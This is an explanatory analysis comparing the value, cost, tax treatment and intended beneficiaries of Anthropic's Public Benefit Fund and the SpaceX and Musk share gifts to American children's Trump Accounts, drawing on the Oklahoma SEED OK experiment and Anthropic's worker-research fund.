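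Shotwell published the exact limits on 30 October, according to Reuters' *SpaceX’s Shotwell says 2 million shares to be gifted* (2026). The income limit applies to the child's ZIP code, whatever the family earns. Children in ZIP codes with too few residents for reliable income data also qualify. Shotwell said the shares were already moving into escrow, where a third party holds them until delivery, and that families should hear by the following Monday.

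She also expected to finalize a separate gift within weeks for children of military families serving overseas, children in foster care, and children in eligible Texas counties whose families earn $90,000 or less. Because the Texas limit applies to the family's own income, this gift could reach some of the poorer children whom the ZIP code test leaves out.

A child can receive more than one of these gifts. For example, a 14-year-old who has an active account and lives in a ZIP code that meets the Shotwells' limit could receive one SpaceX share from the Shotwells and one from the company by the end of December, then a third from Musk the following summer.

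## What each pledge is worth

In *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, a 25 October column in the Indian magazine Open, Pillai (2026) valued Anthropic's 5% at $48 billion and Musk's October pledge at around $10 billion. By early December the Fund's shares were worth about twice as much, and the SpaceX gift, by then two shares per child, could come to about $18 billion. Each estimate is a number of shares multiplied by the price on a particular day.

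### The Fund's shares

The $48 billion is 5% of $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in its May 2026 funding round. That was its last private round, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The May price was still the latest in October, but it was only a rough guide. A few investors negotiate the price in a private round, and they usually buy preferred shares, which put them ahead of ordinary stockholders if the company fails. The headline valuation is calculated as if every other share had the same protection.

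Anthropic wrote in its S-1, filed on 26 October, that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares to the Fund, or 5% of its fully diluted shares on 30 June. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an explainer from a site that discloses it is built with Claude, quotes the filing. A fully diluted count includes shares that employees and others could still get through options and similar rights. The wording means the shares were already in the Fund by 26 October, although the filing doesn't mention a stockholder vote.

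The Fund's Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that trade on the Nasdaq, so the market price is a reasonable way to value them. At the offer price of $83, they were worth $70.3 billion. 5% of the $1.5 trillion valuation would be $75 billion, but that is too high because the listing diluted the Fund's stake to about 4.6%.

The price fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Those prices value the Fund's shares at $63 billion and $90 billion. On 4 December the stock reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. That drop reduced the value of the Fund's shares by about $8 billion.

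Some investors thought even the offer price was too high. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, called the valuation "too rich for our tastes" in an interview (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). If he is right, the Fund will eventually be worth less than $70 billion.

### The SpaceX shares

SpaceX already had a market price in October, so its figures are easier to check. In the Associated Press article *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company*, Chapman (2026) multiplied about 73 million children by the 16 October closing price of $146.03 to get $10.66 billion. In *Elon Musk, Anthropic pledge to give away billions of dollars in shares*, Deutscher (2026) used 72 million children and got $10.5 billion. The difference hardly matters, since a $2 change in the share price would move the total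 by about as much.

Lin valued the November expansion the same way. Two shares at the 25 November close of $127.44 come to about $255 per child, or nearly $18 billion for almost 70 million accounts. The share price had fallen about 13% since 16 October, from $146 to $127, so Musk's increase from one share to two raised the value of the gift to each child by only 75%.

SpaceX's share price has recovered a little since then. According to EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026), it stood at $134 before the market opened on 7 December, up 1.51%, which implies a previous close of about $132. At $132, two shares are worth $264 and the whole gift about $18.5 billion. Few shares trade before the market opens, so this is only a rough update.

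The number of recipients makes the total much more uncertain than recent price changes do, because unclaimed accounts may not count. If only ten million accounts qualified, and Musk matched only those, the gift would be worth about $2.5 billion at the 25 November price. If he still gave his own share to 70 million children, it would be worth about $10 billion. A child who received both shares would have $255 in either case, so the figure per child is more reliable than the total.

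Musk's half of the gift isn't due until June 2027, but the delay alone doesn't make it worth less today. Cash promised for next year is worth less than the same amount now because the recipient misses a year's interest. A share's current price already reflects what investors expect it to be worth later, so a promised share loses value through waiting only if the company pays dividends in the meantime. The child does bear the risk that the price will fall. SpaceX stock peaked at about $226 a few days after its June listing, which would have made two shares worth about $450. If the price drops below $125, two shares will be worth less than the Dells' $250 in cash.

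### The additional 2% rule

Anthropic's October announcement didn't give the baseline for the board's 2% additions, and there were two ways to read the 50% steps.

Suppose the company reaches three times its baseline. If each step is half of the baseline, it has passed four milestones, at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the baseline, and the Fund could hold 13%. If each milestone is instead 50% above the previous one, the company has passed only two, at 1.5 and 2.25 times the baseline, and the Fund could hold 9%. With the May valuation as the baseline, the Fund would be worth about $376 billion on the first reading and $261 billion on the second.

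According to Token Runner, the S-1 defines the baseline as the public offering price, which Anthropic later set at $83, and places each milestone 50% above the one before it. The table shows what the Fund's shares would be worth at each milestone if the board added nothing and if it added the full 2% every time.

| Share price | Multiple of the offer price | Fund's maximum stake | Value with no additions | Value with every addition |
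|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | 1 | 5% | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | $105 billion | About $150 billion |
| $186.75 | 2.25 | 9% | $158 billion | About $300 billion |
| $280.13 | 3.375 | 11% | $237 billion | About $550 billion |

The percentages come from Token Runner and are slightly too high because they ignore dilution from the listing. The values in the last column assume that Anthropic has about 18.4 billion fully diluted shares after the listing and issues no more.

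At three times the offer price, a share would cost $249 and the company would be worth about $4.5 trillion. The Fund's existing shares would be worth $211 billion. Two full additions would bring in roughly 740 million more shares, worth about $185 billion, and raise the total to just under $400 billion. The board is not required to make these additions, which account for almost half of that total.

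To reach a milestone, the stock must have closed above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average price over the ten days before the Fund receives new shares must also be above it. On 4 December the price came within 33 cents of the first milestone, $124.50, but had never closed above that level. Even if it closed above $124.50 every trading day from 7 December, the board could not make the first addition until about mid-April 2027.

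Anthropic compared the rule to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives, and said it was directing that equity to the public benefit instead. Like the rule, such awards tend to pay out when a company's value passes a series of targets. The comparison explains why the Fund can grow with the share price, but an executive who meets the conditions of an award is normally entitled to the stock, while the Fund has no such claim.

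### The claim of 20%

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares "will be dedicated to the public good". The Fund makes up a quarter of that. The other 15% or so comes from the co-founders' 80% pledge and the employee matching program, in which about half of Anthropic's employees take part. Both predate the October announcement. The 20% does not include any later additions under the 2% rule.

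Anthropic didn't say how much of the 15% comes from each source, so readers can't fully separate the company's giving from that of individuals. The co-founders and employees are giving away their own property, but the company provides the matching shares. At the top matching rate of three for one, Anthropic supplies three quarters of the combined gift. The matching shares bring the company's total contribution above 5%, by an amount it hasn't published. Anthropic reported in its S-1 that it spent $541 million on the matching program in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses.

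Deutscher calculated that the 20% could be worth $400 billion if Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation it reportedly hoped for. At the actual offer price, it was worth about $300 billion, including the Fund's $70 billion. Comparing the full $300 billion with the SpaceX gift would be misleading, because that total combines the company's own giving with the personal giving of seven founders and many employees.

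Comparing companies with companies and individuals with individuals is fairer. SpaceX's half of the November expansion was worth about $8.9 billion on 25 November if it covered 70 million accounts, compared with $70 billion for the Fund at its offer price. Musk's half was also worth about $8.9 billion, and its closest match is the co-founders' 80% pledge. The announcement doesn't include the number of shares the founders own, so nobody can reliably value their pledge from it.

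### Both promises per person

The table below divides each total by the number of people who might share it. For the Fund, that number is about 73 million American children or about 342 million US residents. For SpaceX, the amount per child is the price of the shares each child would receive.

| Promise and price used | Total | Per child | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund, May 2026 valuation | $48 billion | $660 | $140 |
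| Fund, offer price of 18 November | $70 billion | $960 | $205 |
| Fund, close of about $121 on 3 December | $102 billion | $1,400 | $300 |
| One SpaceX share, 16 October | $10.7 billion | $146 | $31 |
| Two SpaceX shares, 25 November | $17.8 billion | $255 | $52 |
| Two SpaceX shares, about $132 in early December | $18.5 billion | $264 | $54 |

The Fund was worth about four and a half times as much as Musk's pledge in October and about five and a half times as much as the enlarged gift in early December. In late November, when Anthropic's price was lowest, the ratio was about three and a half. The two companies have similar valuations, so the gap mostly reflects how much of each company the givers promised. The SpaceX gift is 140 million shares, or about 1% of the company, while the Fund holds nearly 5% of Anthropic.

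The figures per child only put the two sums on a common scale, and Anthropic has not promised anybody $960. The Fund could, for example, divide its $70 billion among ten million people who had lost work because of AI, giving them $7,000 each, or give it all to research and charities.

The comparison also changes if the Fund spends slowly. If it paid out 5% a year, roughly the minimum for a private foundation, it would give away about $48 per child each year at the offer price. Musk's promised yearly share would be worth $127 per child at the 25 November price, or about $8.9 billion a year for 70 million children. Eight years of such gifts would be worth about as much as the entire Fund at the offer price. However, Musk has not explained how the yearly gift would work, and Anthropic has not said how quickly the Fund will spend.

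### Turning the shares into cash

A company's share price reflects only the small fraction of its shares that trade on a given day, so someone with hundreds of millions of shares can't assume they could sell them all at that price.

Shares are hardest to sell when the company is private. Sellers have no exchange on which to find buyers, the company can often block a transfer, and buyers who might struggle to resell the shares will want a discount. Anthropic was private in October, so even if $965 billion was a fair value, the company probably could not have sold the Fund's 5% quickly for $48 billion.

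The listing made the Fund's stake easier to sell, but the stake is still very large by market standards. Krudy reported that Anthropic sold 980 million shares in the basic offering, up from 825 million because demand was strong. The Fund holds 86% as many shares. Selling them all at once would be nearly as large as that offering, the largest public offering ever, and buyers would probably expect a lower price. A 10% discount on the offer price would cost the Fund about $7 billion.

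Other holders may want to sell at the same time. In MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Michael Kramer warned that billions of locked-up shares could depress the share price over the next year. The price had already fallen from $111.50 at the first day's opening to $88.30 at the close on 20 November.

The Fund could reduce its effect on the share price by selling gradually. Selling everything over a year would mean selling about 3.4 million shares every trading day, worth roughly $280 million at the offer price. The market for such a large company could probably absorb that. But the Fund would receive the average price over the year, which could be far from the price on the day it started.

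The Fund could also give shares to charities or individuals and let them decide when to sell. According to Token Runner, the S-1 allows the Fund to donate or sell its shares. Until it does either, the shares don't make Anthropic any richer, because a company can't create wealth by holding its own stock. Anthropic therefore doesn't count them as outstanding in its accounts while its subsidiary holds them, although they are legally outstanding.

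A child with two SpaceX shares could sell them at the market price without affecting it, but the holding rules will prevent most children from selling until at least December 2031. The share price when they can sell will matter much more to them than the $127.44 used in the November estimate.

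## Who bears the cost

A person who gives away their own shares pays for the whole gift. When a company issues new shares and gives them away, every existing shareholder pays a little through dilution. If the company instead puts the new shares into an entity it owns, its shareholders have not yet lost anything, because they still own that entity through the company.

Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 100 shares, so each is worth $10. If one holder gives five of her shares to a charity, she loses $50 and nobody else loses anything. If the company gives the charity five new shares, there are 105 shares worth about $9.52 each, and the holders of the original 100 lose about $48 between them. If the company puts the five new shares into its own subsidiary, those holders lose nothing because they still own the whole company.

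Dilution costs shareholders money only when the company gets too little in return. Anthropic created about 1.4 billion shares for its November offering and private sale, and it expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, according to Zinner. Its shareholders ended up owning a smaller percentage of the company, but the company had more money. SpaceX, by contrast, will get no money for the shares it gives to children.

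### SpaceX's new shares

The October pledge would have cost only Musk. The November expansion extended the cost to SpaceX's other stockholders. Randall (2026) writes in *SpaceX share issuance for kids complicates Tesla merger math* that this change matters to investors.

Lin calculated that adding 70 million shares to SpaceX's 13.58 billion would dilute existing holders by about 0.5%. At the 25 November price, that would cost them about $8.9 billion, or 65 cents a share. Someone with $10,000 of SpaceX stock would lose about $51. The price often moves by more than that in a day, so it can't show whether investors minded. If only ten million accounts qualified, the dilution would be less than 0.1%.

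The effect on votes is smaller because the children's shares are Class A, which carry one vote each, while shares in SpaceX's other main class, Class B, carry ten. The 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares carry about 61.6 billion votes in total. The children's shares add 70 million votes, or about 0.1%.

Lin puts Musk's stake at about 45% of SpaceX, so Musk bears about $4 billion of the cost of the company's gift, and the other holders bear the remaining $4.9 billion. Musk controls about 82% of the votes, and the new shares would reduce that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. SpaceX's release mentions no stockholder vote on the gift, and Musk could decide such a vote by himself.

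Musk still pays for most of the two gifts combined. His own share for each of 70 million children would cost him another $8.9 billion, bringing his part to about $12.9 billion, or 72% of the $17.8 billion total.

The company's gift could also reduce its reported profit. Companies that donate new stock to charity usually record its market value as an expense, even though they spend no cash. If SpaceX did the same, it would report about $8.9 billion less profit. This could affect whether SpaceX can join the S&P 500, an index of large US companies that normally requires positive net income. According to Randall, J.P. Morgan said in a November research note that the index committee might waive some requirements if SpaceX merged with Tesla.

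That merger could spread the cost to Tesla's stockholders. Randall cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two companies are in advanced talks about an all-stock deal, in which Tesla's holders would receive a set number of SpaceX shares for each Tesla share. The Journal put the companies' combined value at roughly $3.5 trillion, about half of it Tesla's, so Tesla's holders would own about half of the merged company. If the negotiators ignored the 70 million new shares, those holders would bear about half of the $8.9 billion. Musk's part would fall to about a third, because he controls only about 20% of Tesla's votes.

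The negotiators can avoid this by giving Tesla's holders about 0.5% more SpaceX shares. They seem unlikely to overlook the issue. Alexandra Merz, chief executive of L&F Investor Services, said the committees of independent directors handling the talks would take the new shares into account.

### How much of his stake Musk would give

Musk's gift does not dilute other shareholders, because the shares already exist. *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026) estimates that it would use about 1% of his stake, while Inside the Suits estimates about 1.5%. Both use a figure close to 72 million children, so the difference must come from their figures for how many shares he owns.

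| Basis for counting Musk's shares | Shares | 72 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| His ownership report of June 2026 | About 4.8 billion | 1.5% |
| 45% of SpaceX, as Lin reports | About 6.1 billion | 1.2% |
| The most his lock-up could cover, counting conversions into Class A | 6.4 billion | 1.1% |

Exactly 1% would require 7.2 billion shares, more than half of SpaceX, so Goswami's estimate is probably rounded from 1.1% or 1.2%.

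The ownership report also seems to leave out some shares that Musk can vote. The holdings it lists for his main trust would give him about 63% of the votes, well short of 82%. The difference may be stock that SpaceX has awarded him but that he keeps only if the company meets certain targets. If so, he would give up an estimated 1.5% of the shares he fully owns, or 1.1% or 1.2% of all the shares he might own.

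Giving 70 million shares would barely affect Musk's control of SpaceX. The Class A shares in his main trust would cover a dozen such gifts before he had to use any of his stock that carries ten votes per share. But the yearly gift he promised on Thanksgiving would take 700 million shares over ten years, or between 11% and 15% of his holdings.

### Anthropic's shares in its own subsidiary

Anthropic didn't say in its October announcement whether the 5% would be new shares or what class they would be, as The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026) pointed out. They are almost certainly new. A company owns none of its own stock unless it has bought some back, and buying 847 million shares at the May valuation would have cost Anthropic about $48 billion.

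If all of those shares went to outsiders, the other holders' percentages would fall by about 4.6%, roughly nine times the dilution from SpaceX's gift. For now, the shares are in the Fund, which Anthropic owns.

Under section 160(c) of Delaware's corporation law, a company can't vote its own shares or count them toward a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. The same applies to its shares held by another corporation if the company controls most of the votes for that corporation's directors. Otherwise, managers could use the company's own stock to keep themselves in power.

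The ban probably covers the Fund, even though the section refers to a "corporation" and the Fund is an LLC. In *Speiser v. Baker* (1987), Delaware's Court of Chancery looked past the formal structure of a group of companies and applied the section according to its purpose. The Fund's Class N shares carry no vote on general matters, so the ban would matter only in the rare votes that the law gives to each class separately, such as a vote on a charter change that specifically harms Class N holders.

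US accounting rules treat the shares in much the same way. A parent company combines its subsidiaries' accounts with its own, so the Fund's shares don't count as outstanding in the combined accounts and don't reduce earnings per share.

Anthropic's stockholders lost nothing when the company put the shares into the Fund. If the Fund sells shares at the market price, the other holders' percentages fall, but Anthropic owns the cash. Their loss comes when the Fund gives away the shares or the cash. If Anthropic took the shares back, as the law professor Steven Dean said it could, its stockholders would bear no cost.

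If investors expect the Fund to give everything away, they should already pay about 4.6% less for each share. The $83 offer price would then have allowed for the gift, and the cost would fall on the people and companies that owned Anthropic before the listing. If investors assumed that the Fund would give away little, newer stockholders would share the cost of a large gift. It isn't possible to tell from the share price alone what investors assumed.

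If the Fund gave away its whole stake at $83 a share, the cost would be about $70 billion. Amazon would bear about $10 billion of it and Google about $9 billion, though neither has a say in the Fund's decisions. But Anthropic made the original 5% subject to stockholder approval, which gave at least some of those paying a chance to reject it.

Shares that leave the Fund would generally become Class A, which would also dilute the votes of existing Class A shares. There can be at most about 13 billion of these, because Amazon's and Google's stakes are in Class N, so adding 847 million would reduce each existing share's voting weight by at least 6%. A gift of the whole Fund would not reduce the co-founders' control, because the charter fixes their company's share of the vote at 50.1%.

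Shares added under the 2% rule would dilute holders further, but only after large gains. A stockholder with $1,000 of shares at the offer price would have $1,500 at the first milestone. If the board added 2% and the Fund gave those shares away, the holding would still be worth about $1,470.

### Madoff's $7 billion

A donor's tax savings reduce government revenue, so the government can bear part of the cost of a gift. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that Musk's October pledge could save him about $7 billion in tax on roughly $10 billion of stock if he gave it through a charity. She gave no breakdown, but the combined savings on three federal taxes can come close to her figure.

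| Tax | How giving to charity could reduce it | Saving on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | He deducts the shares' full market value, which saves at most 35% under rules that began in 2026 | $3.5 billion |
| Capital gains tax | He avoids the 23.8% he would owe if he sold shares that had cost him almost nothing | $2.4 billion |
| Estate tax | The remaining $4.1 billion is no longer in his estate, where the rate is 40% | $1.6 billion |

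These add up to $7.5 billion, which is about as much as the rules allow. Musk would probably save less.

Musk's income tax saving depends on whether he has enough income. A donor can deduct gifts of appreciated stock only up to 30% of income each year if the stock goes to a public charity, or 20% if it goes to most private foundations. Any excess carries forward for five years and then expires. To use a $10 billion deduction in full, Musk would need at least $33 billion of income over six years, or $50 billion if he gave to a foundation. Most of his wealth is in shares, which produce no taxable income while he holds them.

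Musk saves capital gains tax only if he would otherwise have sold the shares. Inside the Suits quotes him saying in May 2026, "I'm not selling any shares." If he kept them until he died, his heirs would owe no tax on the gains made during his lifetime, because the law would treat the shares' value at his death as their purchase price.

If Musk never sold the shares and had little income to deduct the gift from, his tax saving would come almost entirely from estate tax. He would save up to $4 billion, since the whole $10 billion would otherwise be in his estate. Very rich families often use trusts to reduce estate tax, so the actual saving could be lower.

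### Whether a gift to Trump Accounts qualifies

A gift directly from Musk to children's accounts would not qualify for an income tax deduction. US law allows deductions for gifts to charities and governments but not for gifts to individuals, however many there are. He could give the shares to a charity that passed them on to the accounts, and Madoff's estimate assumes an arrangement like this. In November Musk wrote that his share would come "directly from me", though he may not have been referring to tax.

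Giving the shares directly might create a tax bill. The federal gift tax is 40% on large lifetime gifts, with an annual exclusion of $19,000 per recipient in 2026. A single share is worth far less than that, but the exclusion covers only gifts that the recipient can use right away, which the rules for Trump Accounts generally prevent. Unless the Treasury or Congress has made an exception for the accounts, Musk could owe about $3.6 billion on $8.9 billion of shares. Giving through a charity would avoid the gift tax, so he has a strong reason to do so even if he can't use the income tax deduction.

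The children owe no tax when the shares arrive, only when they withdraw the money.

### The companies' deductions

If SpaceX gave its half of the gift through a charity, a full deduction at the 21% corporate tax rate would save it about $1.9 billion. But a company can deduct gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income, and since 2026 it gets no deduction for the first 1%. To deduct $8.9 billion in one year, SpaceX would need at least $89 billion of taxable income. It could carry the excess forward for five years, but it would still need very large profits to use it all.

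Anthropic probably got no deduction for putting shares into the Fund. Federal income tax law normally ignores an LLC with a single owner, so it treats those shares as if Anthropic still owned them. If the Fund later gives shares to a charity, Anthropic can claim a deduction within the same limits as SpaceX. Direct payments from the Fund to individuals, such as workers who have lost their jobs to AI, would not count as charitable gifts.

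At the offer price, deducting the whole $70 billion would save Anthropic about $15 billion but require more than $700 billion of taxable income. If Anthropic had given all the shares to a charity in October, the five-year limit would have started immediately, and most of the deduction would probably have expired. The LLC lets the company spread its gifts over many years and deduct more as its profits grow. The Fund can also sell its shares without owing capital gains tax, because a company pays no tax on money it receives for its own stock.

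## Who is meant to benefit

SpaceX and Musk have promised a universal gift, the same for every American child whatever their circumstances. Anthropic has not promised anything to anyone in particular, but its one example of a problem for the Fund is the harm AI might do to workers. Helping only the workers whom AI had harmed would be a targeted gift, because it would depend on what had happened to them.

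The main argument for targeting is that each person gets more when fewer people share the money. The $17.8 billion that would give 70 million children about $255 each could instead give $17,800 each to a million people who had lost their jobs. A universal gift also goes to people who don't need it, since a billionaire's child gets as many shares as any other child.

Universal giving avoids having to decide who qualifies, which can be hard. A donor giving a share to every child needs little more than a list of accounts. By contrast, the United States for decades ran Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. Workers had to petition the Labor Department, which then investigated whether imports or a move overseas had contributed to the layoffs. Showing that AI caused a job loss would often be harder. A freelance translator, for instance, may lose clients one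 at a time, and none of them has to explain why they left.

### Musk's case for direct ownership

Musk made his argument in a single sentence in October. As Lin reported, he called shares "stakes in the future economy" and said that giving them "directly to the people is the way". Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. Much of the wealth of the future economy will go to people who own shares in companies like SpaceX.
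2. People who own no shares will miss most of it.
3. Giving everyone the same number of shares spreads ownership without anyone having to choose who deserves them.
4. Owners who want the public to benefit should therefore give shares directly to people.

The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of all stock held by households, according to Federal Reserve data. This inequality is a reason for more people to own shares in general, not SpaceX shares in particular. Musk pledged SpaceX shares because they are what he has to give, but an index fund is also a stake in the future economy and depends much less on one company.

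Musk also made a choice about who benefits by limiting the gift to American children. Within that group, he can't favor his friends or leave out families he dislikes, and no family has to prove that it deserves the gift. This is an advantage over a fund whose owner picks the recipients.

### Madoff's objection to the size of the gift

Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that $150 of SpaceX stock would do "nothing" for anyone. She thought Musk and SpaceX would gain more from the plan than anyone who received a share, partly through good publicity.

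She spoke on 20 October, before the gift grew to two shares and Musk promised another every year. If the yearly gifts arrive, a child who receives one share a year from birth to age 17 would own 18 shares, worth about $2,300 at the 25 November price.

Two shares alone would be a small gift even if they did well. At 7% a year, roughly the long-run average for US stocks after inflation, $255 would grow to about $860 in 18 years. That might buy a laptop for college but wouldn't cover much tuition. A family that needs money now would benefit even less because of the limits on selling and withdrawals.

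Madoff is right that the gift would do almost nothing for a family's present needs. But Musk's stated aim is ownership, and owning a little stock could matter if it changed how families save or what children expect of their future. Lin reports that Christopher Brankin, a markets advisor at the brokerage Mitrade, expects the gift to create a "financially literate client pipeline" for trading platforms. That would add the platforms to Madoff's examples of who would benefit besides the children, but he also assumes that children will learn something about investing.

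### The Oklahoma experiment

In a long-running experiment called SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK), the Center for Social Development at Washington University in St. Louis has tested whether a small account can change a child's prospects. The researchers randomly selected children born in Oklahoma in 2007, then randomly assigned each to a treatment or control group.

The 1,358 children in the treatment group each received $1,000 in the state's 529 plan, a tax-advantaged way to save for education, according to a summary from the Asset Funders Network. The 1,346 children in the control group did not. The accounts opened automatically, and the researchers later made modest extra deposits. Since only chance decided who got the money, any large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the account.

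The effect on families' own saving was small at first. *Do Child Development Accounts promote account holding, saving, and asset accumulation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2011) found that treatment families had saved an average of $47 of their own money in 529 accounts, compared with $13 for control families. Treatment families held an estimated $1,040 more in total 529 assets, nearly all of it from the $1,000 deposit.

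The accounts also had effects beyond money. Beverly, Clancy and Sherraden (2016), in *The early positive impacts of Child Development Accounts*, reported benefits for educational expectations, mothers' mental health and children's development, often greater for disadvantaged children. By their mid-teens, children with accounts were more hopeful about the future and had stronger math skills than those without, according to the Mott Foundation's *Seeding the future*. The children with accounts had an average of $4,373 in total savings, but this figure does not measure the experiment's effect, because families in the control group could save too.

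There are two reasons for caution about these results. Brown School's *New Research* describes a survey from 2020, when the children were 12 or 13 and it was too early to tell whether the accounts got more of them into college. And Michael Sherraden, one of the experiment's researchers, had proposed the policy it tests, as *The SEED for Oklahoma Kids Child Development Account Experiment* (Beverly, Clancy and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges. Random assignment makes it harder for a researcher's hopes to shape the results, but a replication by an independent team would be more convincing.

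SEED OK is still good evidence that giving a child a modest account at birth can do more than its dollar value suggests. It is much weaker evidence for the SpaceX gift, which differs in several ways:

- **Size.** $1,000 in 2008 is worth about $1,500 in today's money, or roughly six times the value of two SpaceX shares.
- **What the child already has.** The treatment group got an account and a deposit, while the control group got neither. Nearly every eligible American child already has a Trump Account, so SpaceX would only be adding stock to it. The federal government's $1,000 for newborns is much closer to what the researchers tested.
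- **Purpose.** A 529 plan is for education, which may be why the accounts raised educational expectations. Trump Accounts have no such purpose.
- **Age.** The Oklahoma children had their accounts from infancy. A 16-year-old who gets a SpaceX share has little time for either the stock or any change in outlook to grow.

The type of investment matters too. A 529 plan usually spreads money across many companies, so a child's savings don't depend on any one of them. In a 2018 study of US stocks since 1926, the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder found that most had earned less over their lifetimes than Treasury bills, which are among the safest investments. A few successful companies produced most of the market's gains. SpaceX is much larger than most of the companies in that study and could be one of the successes, but a child who owns only its stock can't count on that. Nobody has tested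 whether a small account still makes children more hopeful after it loses half its value.

The larger benefits for disadvantaged children also suggest that a donor could achieve more per dollar by giving these children more, as the Shotwells' gift tries to do. But SEED OK reached them by giving every child in the treatment group an account, without asking families to prove they were poor.

### Anthropic's case for a flexible fund

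Anthropic's argument starts from harm to workers. In its October announcement and its earlier policy proposals, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may create enormous economic value, but it could also cause instability for many workers.
2. Nobody knows how severe this will be, so nobody yet knows the right remedy.
3. A fund that can make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations" can adapt as the answer becomes clearer.
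4. The company should therefore commit the shares now and decide later how to use them.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended different government responses for three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, it favors measures such as training grants and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. At 10%, it prioritizes larger unemployment benefits. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, the government may need to replace the income of much of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income, but Anthropic says it is less sure how to respond in that case.

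Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in an essay published the same day. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that the challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". He suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income. So he supports universal payments if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, but he wants the government to provide them.

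One of Anthropic's proposals is close to what Musk is doing. For the 5% scenario, it wants the government to let more people have "pre-distributive capital accounts", which give people investments before they need the money. It also wants the accounts to hold more kinds of investments, and complained that existing ones could hold only index funds, not a stake in AI companies. That was true of Trump Accounts in June, before the Treasury opened them to donated stock. Since SpaceX owns xAI, Musk's gift would put shares in an AI developer into those accounts. Anthropic and Musk seem to disagree more about whether direct gifts are the best use of all the money than about whether children should own such shares.

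Holding Anthropic shares has one advantage for a fund meant to help displaced workers. If Anthropic's models replace many workers, the company will probably be worth more, so the Fund would have more to spend when people needed it. This works less well if a competitor's models cause most of the job losses, because Anthropic's shares could then fall while unemployment rose.

Not knowing the remedy is a weak reason for not naming anyone who would receive it. Anthropic could promise the Fund to workers who lose their jobs to AI and still leave open whether to help them with cash, training or something else. Instead, it mentions the labor market only as an example, so it could spend the whole Fund on medical research without breaking its promise.

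### The $200 million for research

The announcement mentioned $200 million that Anthropic had already committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. It had announced this money on 10 June 2026 for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which is separate from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The $200 million is about 0.3% of what the Public Benefit Fund's shares were worth at the offer price.

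Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published on 22 July, explains what the money is for. It will pay outside organizations to run large trials and pilot programs in five areas:

- how employers bring AI into the workplace
- retraining and job placement
- income support for people whom AI displaces
- ways to give workers a stake in AI-driven growth
- public investment, such as guaranteed jobs in public services

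Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the $200 million would cover about seven to forty projects. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't apply on their own behalf. One project idea is a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands selected job programs to see how they would cope with a major disruption. Another is to pay people an unconditional income they could live on and measure the effects on their work, wellbeing and families.

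The list also includes randomized trials of capital accounts. Anthropic's money could therefore produce better evidence than SEED OK can on accounts like the ones Musk is using. A few workers would benefit directly by taking part in a pilot, but the main product is knowledge, which will help other workers only if a government or donor acts on it. The Public Benefit Fund could be that donor, though Anthropic hasn't promised to follow the results.

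### The missing recipients

Because no recipients have been named, it is hard to know whether or how anyone will benefit from the Fund, as Boston University law professor Steven Dean told Marketplace in October. This uncertainty is more serious because the Fund has no duty to pay out.

Anthropic's best reply is that choosing too early could waste the money. If the fund committed in 2026 to retraining translators, for example, AI might later take over the jobs they had trained for. This is a good reason not to fix every detail, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic has given no criteria for choosing recipients and no date for deciding on them. Waiting also leaves Anthropic, which sells AI, to judge which people AI has harmed, and it might be reluctant to blame its own products.

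Sorace and colleagues reported on 19 October that Anthropic had not answered Musk's call to give the shares directly to the public, and it doesn't appear to have answered since. The closest thing to a response may be a gift to Trump Accounts that Treasury Secretary Bessent expects from one of Anthropic's founders. Bessent named neither the donor nor the amount when he mentioned the gift on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026), and there is no sign that Musk's challenge prompted it.

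### Three people under the published terms

The table shows what three imaginary people could expect under the terms published by 6 December 2026.

| Person | From SpaceX and Musk | From Anthropic's Fund |
|---|---|---|
| A 45-year-old American translator without children who loses work to AI | Nothing | Nothing promised, though she fits Anthropic's example |
| A newborn in Ohio | Up to two shares, worth about $255 on 25 November | Nothing promised |
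| A data labeler in Kenya | Nothing | Nothing promised, though the terms don't exclude her |

**The translator** is too old for a Trump Account and has no child who could have one. If she owns SpaceX stock through a retirement fund, she will bear a tiny part of the cost of the company's gift. She is the kind of worker Anthropic describes, but she can't apply to the Fund. The research money might help her if a university near her ran a suitable pilot and accepted her. Many translators are freelancers, whom ordinary unemployment insurance usually doesn't cover, and the research agenda includes support for people who never qualified for it.

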